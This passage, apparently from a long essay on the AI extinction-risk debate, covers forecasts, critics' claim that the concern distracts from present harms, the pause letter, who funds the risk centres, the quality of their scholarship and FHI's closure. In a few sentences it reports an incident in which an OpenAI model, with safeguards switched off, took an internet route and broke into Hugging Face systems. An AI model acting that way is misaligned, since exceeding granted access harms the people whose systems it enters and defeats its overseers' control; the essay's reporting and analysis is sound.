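Baum avoids part of the dispute by noting that some decisions do not need a precise probability. If an AI company can cheaply stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, it should do so whether the chance of extinction is 0.1 or 10 per cent.

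The surveys are also good enough for some decisions. A $10 million study that removes a thousandth of the risk is worth its cost if the risk exceeds 1 in 4,100. The superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the tournament, gave a median of about 1 in 260 for AI, which is high enough to justify the study if it works that well. Both groups also thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which is some reason to give AI a large share of the attention.

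The estimates are much less useful for judging a drastic restriction. Suppose one would cost $1 trillion and reduce the danger by a tenth. If a government values a life at $5,000, the danger would have to be about 24 per cent to justify the restriction. The safety leaders' median is just high enough and the AI researchers' is far too low, so the decision depends on which group the government believes. If it values a life at $10 million, a danger of only about 1 in 8,000 would be enough, and every group's median is well above that. The value placed on a life then matters more than the disagreement between the forecasters.

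But a government would also need to know whether the restriction would remove a tenth of the danger, and most surveys do not cover that. A single probability of doom doesn't even show whether the forecaster thinks catastrophe can be prevented. According to the page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one person may give a high figure because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. The second view is a reason to act, while the first might be a reason to give up.

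Conditional forecasts are more useful for this purpose because they describe what people expect under different conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be about 52 per cent higher if AI improved rapidly than if it improved slowly. Only one of those futures can happen, but people can check the forecast for that one within five years.

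## Does the concern distract from present harms or serve the AI industry?

Some critics of the risk centres say that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming, or that it mainly helps the companies that sell AI. These critics would not be satisfied even if forecasters agreed on a probability, since a person can make either complaint while accepting that AI might one day be very dangerous.

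### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It gathered more than 2,000 signatures within days, including those of Bengio and Musk. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that signatures for LeCun and Xi Jinping were fake, and FLI then began checking new signatories.

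Some of the angriest replies came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". Timnit Gebru, who runs an AI research institute, and the linguist Emily Bender had co-written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. They and their colleagues complained that FLI had ignored the harm that AI companies were already doing. They said the companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, that synthetic media were spreading, and that a few people were gaining too much power.

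This was a little unfair, because FLI had proposed ways to label synthetic media and Gebru and her colleagues had just endorsed the idea. They argued more convincingly that people who describe an AI system as a powerful mind may blame the machine for what it does instead of the company that built it. The four critics wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

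The press coverage of the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the critics had a point. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complained that reporters described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue", like a serial killer. Melanie Mitchell's plainer account was that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Still, people can warn that an AI is dangerous and also hold its developers responsible, just as people who think a dog is dangerous usually blame its owner too.

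Other critics of the letter were more worried about lost time. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that experts had been warning about the present risks of AI for many years. AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* quotes the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, who thought the letter distracted from enforcing rules against companies now. That June, *Nature*'s editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that such talk helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

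Price replied that people can worry about both kinds of risk, and that decisions about today's AI will limit what anyone can do about tomorrow's. He admitted that time and money are finite. But a newspaper that runs a story about extinction might drop one about football rather than one about biased software. The extinction story may also make some readers curious enough about AI to read about bias. Whether concern about extinction reduces concern about present harms is therefore an empirical question.

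The distraction argument also depends on the size of the risk more than it first seems to. Moving some attention to the danger from AI is sensible if AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but a waste if the chance is one in a billion.

### What readers worry about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *PNAS*) reports three online experiments on how such narratives affect readers. Between February and June 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 10,800 people to groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the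 answers.

The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | First measurement | Repeat in June 2024 |
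|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will give striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second were clearly more than chance. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction and, at least in the first experiment, also slightly more worried about immediate harms. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

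The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real drop of 0.42 among those participants is unlikely, though a drop of 0.1 is possible.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treated the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

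She is right to be cautious, because the participants gave their ratings straight after reading a few headlines, while the critics worry about years of coverage. The experiment also added extinction stories without removing any others. Its comparison with people who read nothing therefore cannot measure what readers miss when an editor replaces a story about bias with one about extinction.

The public may pay too little attention to extinction for it to crowd out much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

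### Money, research and laws

Readers' concern is easier to measure than the effect on resources that worried the critics. No one has fully worked out where the money would have gone without the extinction warnings, but some grants give a rough idea.

In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. In August 2023, a few months after the CAIS statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Talk of extinction did not cause these organisations to run out of money, though they might have received more without it.

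Research posts are harder to count, so published papers have to serve as a proxy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 that mixed the two. "Safety" included practical subjects such as making systems reliable, so the number of papers on extinction must be much smaller. Ethics has survived as a field, although the similar numbers of papers do not show how many ethicists universities would otherwise have hired.

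Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups, and they blame this partly on the distraction argument itself. The split may be less severe than that figure suggests, because half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The work also overlaps. Researchers can use the same methods for seeing inside a model to look for racial bias or for signs of deception. Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers, argued in the *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving AI's present problems could help to prevent extinction.

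American state legislators have spent most of their effort on present harms. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 new state AI laws that year. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, and only two, in California and New York, required safety reports from developers of the most advanced models. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted another 109 AI laws by 1 July. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, while only Illinois was close to joining California and New York in requiring such reports. Even these safety laws cover harms short of extinction. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), the "catastrophic risks" in such bills include large security failures that injure people or damage infrastructure.

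The number of laws is a poor measure of their strength, and one important protection did suffer. Babwah Brennen reports that broad rules against discrimination by algorithms almost completely collapsed in 2026, after Colorado's legislators cut back the main example. Fear of extinction is an unlikely cause, since it had produced so few laws of its own. A more obvious explanation is that the Trump administration had threatened to sue states, and to withhold broadband money from them, over AI laws it considered too burdensome.

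Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, gave data centres and military AI as examples of what people overlook. But data centres have received plenty of attention. States passed 28 laws about them in the first half of 2026, and dozens of cities paused their construction. State legislators have little say over military AI.

Some of the critics' other concerns do get little attention, but so do some of the safety researchers' concerns. Researchers at MIT used a language model to classify about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American. Few covered environmental harm or the concentration of power, which was one of Gebru's main complaints. Few covered the dangers of AI agents acting together either, though these worry safety researchers a great deal. Many more covered security, privacy and transparency.

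The best evidence of distraction comes from international politics. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were on subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling the immediate harms. An American executive order issued days earlier is a counterexample, because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs.

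In Europe the effect is harder to judge. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, notes that neither a 2016 American government document nor a 2021 European Commission document on AI listed societal collapse as a risk. In September 2023 von der Leyen repeated the CAIS statement and praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in America. Some months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This order of events fits the distraction argument, but ordinary lobbying by companies that disliked the Act could also explain it. The EU still passed the Act in 2024, with rules for software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

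### Did the industry impose the story?

In the October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made headlines, Ball argued that the industry itself had imposed the extinction story. In Ball's account, people had grown up with tales of intelligent machines, and politicians and reporters were poorly equipped to question technologists. Silicon Valley took advantage of both by promoting the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand. Once people believe that AI is a work of unique genius and that technical progress is inevitable, they easily believe that AI might destroy them. Ball thinks company leaders now believe the myth themselves, and that arguing about probabilities leaves it unchallenged.

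Samuel Butler and Alan Turing warned about machines taking over long before any of today's AI companies existed, so the history doesn't support the word "imposed". MIRI opened in 2000, and FHI opened in 2005 with money from James Martin, a writer on computing. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, reports the story at FHI that Oxford seated donors beside interesting academics at dinner and Bostrom won Martin over. OpenAI opened in December 2015. Former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, as the writer Andrew Doyle notes. Fear of AI therefore helped to create these companies, which could not have invented it.

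AI companies could have spread the idea of AI catastrophe without inventing it. Editors illustrated the Cambridge professors' warning with pictures from *The Terminator* in 2012, but prime ministers and presidents discussed the warning in 2023, when the heads of AI companies were among those giving it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement described both the benefits and the damage from human-level AI as hard to imagine. Enthusiasts and pessimists therefore both encouraged people to believe in immensely capable machines. This version of Ball's argument is much easier to defend, because it requires only that the industry made an old idea more prominent.

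Ball also quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters assume that people who build AI know best what it will do to the world, but an engineer who can train a model may know very little about how governments would respond to a crisis, or how easily a machine could kill people with a virus. Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize is a good reason to listen to him on neural networks, but less reason to accept his forecasts about society.

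Bender's point applies to the sceptics too, because a linguist or a science writer is no better qualified to forecast wars and pandemics. An extinction forecast draws on more kinds of knowledge than any one person has, so reporters should ask an AI researcher what models can do and a virologist what it takes to start a pandemic.

### A sales pitch, or a bid for friendly rules?

The simplest charge against the companies is that the warnings are advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth an enormous investment. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) thinks apocalyptic ideas feed the hype the industry needs to raise money. Ball accepts that many people who give these warnings believe them, but notes that sincere alarm can still work as a sales pitch.

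Spending on AI kept rising while company bosses warned about extinction, so the warnings did not frighten investors away. That does not show that the warnings attracted the money, since investors could also see that the products worked and that customers wanted them. Kayser-Bril notes that tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the evidence that smoking kills, and that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of accidents. If telling people that a product might kill them were such good advertising, other dangerous industries would probably have tried it too.

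A second charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Suppose a new law requires an audit that costs $2 million a year. That is 0.02 per cent of the income of a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent of the income of a start-up that earns $5 million. The large company may welcome the law because it drives the start-up out of business.

Myers West suspects that OpenAI is instead trying to keep its existing products out of regulation. In AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, she says that the company asks for regulation of "artificial general intelligence", or of models above some threshold, which leaves out everything it already sells. This would protect its present income, but it would not hurt start-ups, because a rule that covers only the most powerful models does not apply to small developers. Critics who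 accuse a company of regulatory capture therefore have to look at the particular law.

The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the simple claim that they warn of AI's dangers in order to get regulated. OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on advanced models before it endorsed Illinois's, which will require outside audits from 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI saw the bill as a way for a few large states to in effect set a national standard. A company might reasonably prefer one demanding rule to 50 different ones. But the record of opposition doesn't rule out the possibility that a company would call for regulation in general while opposing each actual bill.

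The warnings have also persuaded people who have no wish to help the industry. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded that people should be afraid of AI and regulate it aggressively. The article appeared in the left-wing magazine *The Nation* on the same day that Lennard dismissed the warnings as a distraction. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that Bender co-hosts, a guest regretted that Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator, had fallen for the warnings "hook, line, and sinker". Believing them has not made Sanders leave the companies alone, as the companies may have hoped it would.

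*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that the industry leaders who signed the CAIS statement should have shut their data centres at once if they really thought their systems might soon wipe everyone out. The leaders could reply that a less careful company would take their place. That belief is convenient for them, but it might be true. Even if they are hypocrites, that does not make their warning false.

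### Who pays for the centres

Much of the risk centres' money comes from people who made fortunes in the technology industry. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, mainly gives away the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple support effective altruism.

| Centre | Donor | Amount | Main source of the donor's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Open Philanthropy | Over $14.7 million by July 2022 | Facebook |
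| FHI | Open Philanthropy | £14.9 million in 2017 and 2018 | Facebook |
| FLI | Musk Foundation | About $4.2 million in 2021 | Tesla |
| FLI | Vitalik Buterin | Over $600 million in 2021 | Ethereum, a cryptocurrency |

PC Gamer described the Musk Foundation as FLI's largest listed donor, but Buterin's gift that year was more than a hundred times as large as the foundation's. Some money came from outside the technology industry, including the Templeton grant to CSER and the reinsurer Amlin's support for FHI.

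Some of the donors have also backed AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and Tallinn invested in Anthropic. A sceptic may see the same rich people funding both the danger and the warnings about it. But the money has not made the centres loyal to the industry. MIRI accepted millions from Open Philanthropy and now campaigns for a halt that would ruin the leading AI companies' plans.

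Donors can influence a field without corrupting anyone in it. If a foundation funds only people who are already worried about AI, the number of worried researchers will grow even if no evidence of danger appears. Company funding may have a similar effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers and found that researchers increasingly cite work funded by large technology companies, although the share of such work at the top conferences is falling. The citations show that paying for research can influence what other researchers read, but not whether the conclusions are biased.

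### When a motive should count

A conflict of interest makes a warning weaker evidence if it makes the person more likely to warn when there is no danger. Suppose a researcher would warn the public 90 per cent of the time if a danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. A warning then multiplies the odds of danger by nine, which raises a probability of 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Now suppose the hope of a grant would lead the same researcher to warn 60 per cent of the time even if there were no danger. A warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

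The motive makes the second warning almost useless as evidence, but it does not reduce the probability below its initial 1 per cent. Showing that someone profits from alarm is a reason to ignore that person's word, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

By this test, warnings from people who lose something by speaking deserve more trust. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Employees who resign from AI companies give up high salaries. Russell and Bengio are university professors whose jobs do not depend on selling AI products, so it is hard to explain their agreement with company bosses as marketing.

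The agreement is not fully independent, however. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to join a company that promises to prevent one, so the number of worried employees at Anthropic partly reflects who applied for jobs there. Academics have incentives too. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* accuses the educated elite of enjoying these warnings because the proposed remedies always include more institutes, committees and jobs for people like themselves. Gebru and her colleagues worried that academics in AI depend heavily on Silicon Valley for money.

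People who dismiss the danger can also have something to gain. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* notes that Peter Thiel, who has warned against regulating AI out of fear, has invested in OpenAI and other AI companies. Price makes the same point about organisations, where people who resent the cost of a safety engineer's advice may attack the engineer's character. He thinks decision-makers should ignore these attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. This is a sensible rule, though Price co-founded a risk centre and benefits if people follow it.

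Motives matter much less when anyone can check the argument. Ball complained that when CNN asked the researcher who had left Anthropic how AI could cause extinction, the researcher cited the break-in at Hugging Face, which needed no inside knowledge. That weakens the researcher's claim to special authority, but the audience also does not need to trust the researcher, because METR has published an account of what the agents did. By contrast, another Anthropic researcher gave only a number, a chance of over 10 per cent that extinction would happen within ten years, and Ball objected that nobody had asked how. Without an answer, people can judge that figure only by how far they trust the person who gave it.

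## Is the work of the centres good scholarship?

Most people cannot check an argument about superintelligence or engineered viruses themselves, so it matters whether other scholars have checked it. The quality of a centre's research does not depend on whether the danger it studies turns out to be real.

The usual minimum standard for scholarship is peer review, in which a journal asks independent experts to criticise a paper before publishing it. This catches some mistakes, though in a small field the referees may be the author's friends. It is a better sign if researchers answer their critics, make claims that others can soon test, and produce results that people in other fields use.

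By these standards, some of the centres' work is clearly respectable. Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction to the safety argument for particle colliders in *Nature*, where physicists could check it. FHI's estimate of the natural extinction rate appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and anyone who doubts its assumptions can change them and redo the calculation. By contrast, Ord's widely quoted estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is a personal judgement that nobody can test.

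A result can also be influential without being right. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who worked on a programme linked to FHI, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They had classified 70 occupations by hand and used a statistical model to extend those judgements to about 630 more. Economists who looked at the tasks within each job later put the figure at 9 per cent. Sandberg calls the 47 per cent claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)", and many readers mistook an estimate of what machines could do for a forecast of unemployment. The paper, which has been cited thousands of times, was useful because other economists could criticise its method.

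### Cambridge's case for CSER

The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* is a case study of how CSER's research has affected the world outside universities. The university wrote it for the 2021 round of a national assessment that helps to decide how much public money British universities receive. It wanted a good grade, and it chose the people who supplied testimonials. The assessors published only a combined grade for each department's case studies, so this one's grade is not public.

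CSER had organised two international conferences and more than 35 workshops, and its researchers had advised the European Commission on AI and contributed to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers from CSER, FHI and elsewhere, described how criminals and hostile states might use AI, and suggested that developers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. In early 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English. Cambridge's most striking claim to the assessors was that OpenAI's decision followed CSER's recommendation and changed behaviour across the field.

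The timing fits, but several of the report's 26 authors worked at OpenAI, so the company may have been following its own staff's advice. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 OpenAI withheld most of the technical details of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. Secrecy that began as a precaution can also help a company stay ahead of its rivals.

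The report's forecasts have held up well. It predicted that AI would make personalised phishing emails cheaper and faked voices more convincing, and both have happened. These predictions are modest compared with forecasts of human extinction, but people could check them within a few years.

Other parts of the case study are weaker. The University of Cambridge told the assessors that all six publications behind the case study had passed peer review. But it listed the *Malicious Use* report as a paper in an online archive, which does not send papers to referees. The report grew out of a workshop with outside experts, but experts who help write a report are not independent reviewers of it.

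CSER's influence on Parliament also involved the same people at almost every stage. CSER researchers supervised a 2018 paper that recommended a parliamentary group for future generations. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures* that Adrian Currie, a CSER philosopher, edited. CSER researchers then set up the group with members of both Houses and ran its secretariat for the first year. Lord Bird, who became its co-chair, took their advice on a Future Generations Bill and said his campaign would not have started without them. The assessors had asked for this kind of practical effect, but it is not an independent endorsement of the research.

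Cambridge also took credit for a 2014 Vatican workshop that the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER, co-organised. The workshop led to a report that partly informed the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Dasgupta was already a leading environmental economist, so the Vatican might well have listened to him without CSER.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

In 2013, Bostrom updated his complaint about the dung fly. He searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction.

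Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, two humanities scholars, disputed the comparison in their short book *Calamity Theory* (2021). When they repeated the search in March 2020, the results for human extinction were only slightly better. But Scopus had 7,166 papers on genocide, and the literature on particular dangers such as nuclear war was enormous. They also searched JSTOR, another database, and got 66,809 results for human extinction.

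That last figure probably overstates how much has been written about human extinction. A JSTOR search for "extinction" alone gave 134,089 results, and it is hard to believe that half of them were about the end of humanity. The search probably counted any article that contained both words, including those about humans driving a bird to extinction. Bostrom's search had the opposite fault, because it could miss a paper on nuclear winter that did not use his phrase.

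Bostrom was therefore right that few scholars studied human extinction as a subject in itself, but many had studied its possible causes. By 2020 there was so much relevant research that a group led by CSER built a tool to keep track of it. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, by Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, explained how volunteers and a computer program would sort through new publications. In any case, a shortage of papers is a reason to write more, but it doesn't show whether the existing ones are good.

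Schuster and Woods also had a moral objection. Bostrom did not count a genocide as an existential risk, dated man-made existential risks from the invention of nuclear weapons, and called history's worst disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Schuster and Woods saw a colonial attitude in this, since many indigenous peoples had already lived through the destruction of their world.

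A researcher can define a subject narrowly without thinking that nothing else matters. But the criticism points to a gap in the research, because peoples who lost most of their population are among the closest cases for judging whether survivors of a global collapse would recover.

### Criticism from inside

The most thorough critics of the field worked in it. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp was at CSER when they wrote *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the research, and that it combined three beliefs:

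- Transhumanism holds that people should explore becoming, or giving rise to, greatly enhanced beings.
- Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so extra happy lives make the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that people should often choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Cremer and Kemp accepted that many researchers did not hold all three beliefs, but thought the beliefs had shaped the field's basic definitions. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". This puts a fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would find very odd.

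Ord's definition is more neutral. He refers to humanity's "longterm potential", and suggests that people should first make themselves safe and then take their time deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They also complained that the definitions do not state how much potential must be lost, or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent. Two researchers could apply the same definition to the same disaster and disagree about whether it was existential, with no way to settle it.

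They suggested studying the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth wanting. This is good advice, and the centres can take it without giving up much. Extinction is worth studying even if only people alive today count, so a researcher can reject all three techno-utopian beliefs and keep studying it.

Their criticism of the field's methods is harder to answer. Researchers on existential risk tend to list hazards, such as asteroids and AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and whether the response might make things worse. For example, if people sprayed particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and a war stopped the spraying, the warming it had been preventing would happen very quickly. Someone who examined the spraying and the war separately would miss this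 danger, and might think the spraying fairly safe.

Some researchers at CSER already worked in this way. In 2021 Lara Mani and two colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* that a moderate volcanic eruption near busy shipping routes and undersea cables could do worldwide damage. Other scientists can check the maps and the eruption records, so this work is much closer to ordinary risk research than to an estimate of what a superintelligence would do.

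Cremer and Kemp also complained that leading writers treated new technology as almost impossible to stop, although governments had agreed in 1976 not to use the weather as a weapon and seemed to have kept their word. These writers preferred to speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones. The complaint was fair in 2021 but now looks dated, since FLI has called for a pause in AI development and MIRI wants a halt.

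### Could critics speak freely?

In a forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Cremer described writing it as exhausting. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. She reported that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending the effective altruist donors the field relied on. She and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified.

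Several funders replied in public that it was not. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that anyone who had predicted such a reaction did not speak for the foundation, and MacAskill offered to help pay for more criticism of this kind.

These replies are encouraging, but researchers can censor themselves even if no donor would punish them. The best protection is probably a larger number of independent donors, so that someone who offends one can apply to another. The paper's supporters and some of its critics agreed on this in the discussion.

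Other readers thought the paper itself fell short of good scholarship. One objected that it covered too much, often cited a source where it needed an argument, and gave no proper account of the case for speeding up protective technology. Cremer answered that she and Kemp had meant to list open questions, and that nobody expects the field's more orthodox papers to answer every possible objection.

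Cremer and Kemp are better at finding faults than at showing that their own remedies would work. They wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies on extreme risks, partly because diverse groups can solve problems better than uniform ones. Much of their evidence for this came from theory and computer models. They also acknowledged that many people consider the public too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and a vote would not show whether the public is right.

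### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp worried most that research on catastrophe could help cause one. Governments often take special powers in an emergency and then keep them, and no emergency is bigger than the possible end of humanity. The United States, for instance, gave its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons because an attack might leave only minutes to respond. Cremer and Kemp also cited a study that found natural disasters killed more people where governments used more emergency powers, even allowing for the size of the disaster. But governments that are coping badly may be more likely to use these powers, so the study does not prove that the powers caused the extra deaths.

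Their main example was a 2019 paper by Bostrom about a "vulnerable world", in which some future invention would let almost anyone destroy civilisation. He suggested that only constant surveillance might prevent this, and imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, with a box listing its policy implications, so officials could reasonably take it as advice, although a defender can say that it was a thought experiment about a world that may never exist.

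The political scientist Nathan Sears had explored how states might make humanity's survival a goal of security policy. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubted that anyone could speak for humanity as a whole, because states are unequal and have different interests. A powerful state might present its own interests as everyone's, and people have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilisation.

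This is a good reason to be suspicious of drastic measures, but much of what the centres recommend is not drastic. A country can look for new diseases in its sewage, or make AI companies report accidents, under ordinary laws that a later parliament can repeal.

Tom Hobson worked at CSER, so he, Cremer and Kemp all criticised the field while working at its two best-known university centres. CSER did not disown the criticism. Hobson and his colleague SJ Beard included *Democratising Risk* in an anthology they edited in 2024. Kemp later wrote *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapsed societies. The field now includes volcanologists, historians and scholars of international relations as well as moral philosophers.

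The field still lacks an agreed way to judge its own work. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues concluded that it needed better ways to resolve conflicts and more thought about how to tell whether it was making progress.

### Do normal academic rewards suit this research?

Currie, who worked at CSER from 2016 to 2018, argued that part of the problem is how science rewards people. He called a science "well adapted" when its rewards suit the problem it is meant to solve. Universities and funders mostly reward scientists for small, reliable advances on accepted work. Existential risks are unfamiliar and cut across disciplines, so in Currie's view researchers need to explore more unusual ideas, many of which will lead nowhere. A young scientist who does this may have nothing to publish by the time their contract ends.

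FHI's early history supports him. Sandberg writes that academic funders like a subject to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. It produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, a large number for such a small institute. But Sandberg admits that some of this research may have suited FHI's grants better than its purpose.

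Currie's argument justifies more freedom in choosing questions, but not lower standards for the answers. Unusual ideas need stricter checking because fewer of them are right. Suppose referees accept 90 per cent of correct papers and 20 per cent of mistaken ones. In a field where half the papers are correct, about 18 per cent of the accepted ones will be mistaken. In a field where only one paper in 20 is correct, about 81 per cent of the papers the same referees accept will be mistaken.

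### Why did Oxford close FHI?

FHI was at its most successful shortly before its decline. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant funded what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and then, in 2020, barred the institute from hiring. The faculty also barred it from raising money that year. According to Sandberg, it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it.

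Researchers left and FHI could not replace them. Its largest team moved out of the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

Oxford briefly told reporters that it had made the decision after considering how best to organise its research, and it acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field. Sandberg does not mention any complaint from the faculty about the quality of the work, but the only detailed account comes from FHI's side, so the faculty may have complained in private.

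Sandberg also blames the institute. Its staff put too little effort into their relationship with the faculty, misjudged how colleagues would take their messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as FHI grew. They cared little about credentials or what Sandberg calls "the normal academic game". The faculty also had reasons for caution, because it was a philosophy department responsible for experts on pandemics and AI, and a university cannot easily let one institute ignore its hiring rules.

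Bostrom's reputation had also suffered. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, and Oxford investigated. This may have made the faculty less willing to save FHI, but it did not cause the freeze, which had begun three years earlier.

The closure is therefore weak evidence against FHI's scholarship, and much better evidence that a fast-growing institute with a rich outside donor was a poor fit for a philosophy faculty. But it may affect the quality of future research, because many former FHI staff now work for charities or AI companies, where they are freer from university rules but have fewer colleagues from other disciplines to tell them they are wrong.

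CSER is still open in 2026. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Leverhulme centre that grew out of it. The historian Matthew Connelly became CSER's director the same year. He had earlier written *Fatal Misconception*, a critical history of the campaigns to control population growth, so he knew how much harm a false alarm can do.

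## Do the public and governments take the threat seriously?

When CSER's founders announced their plan in 2012, they mainly wanted people to stop dismissing the subject. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they saw some risk that AI would destroy humanity, and a British prime minister was campaigning to keep AI under human control. But few voters treated the danger as a priority, and a politician can want human control of AI without believing it will kill everyone.

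### What pollsters asked

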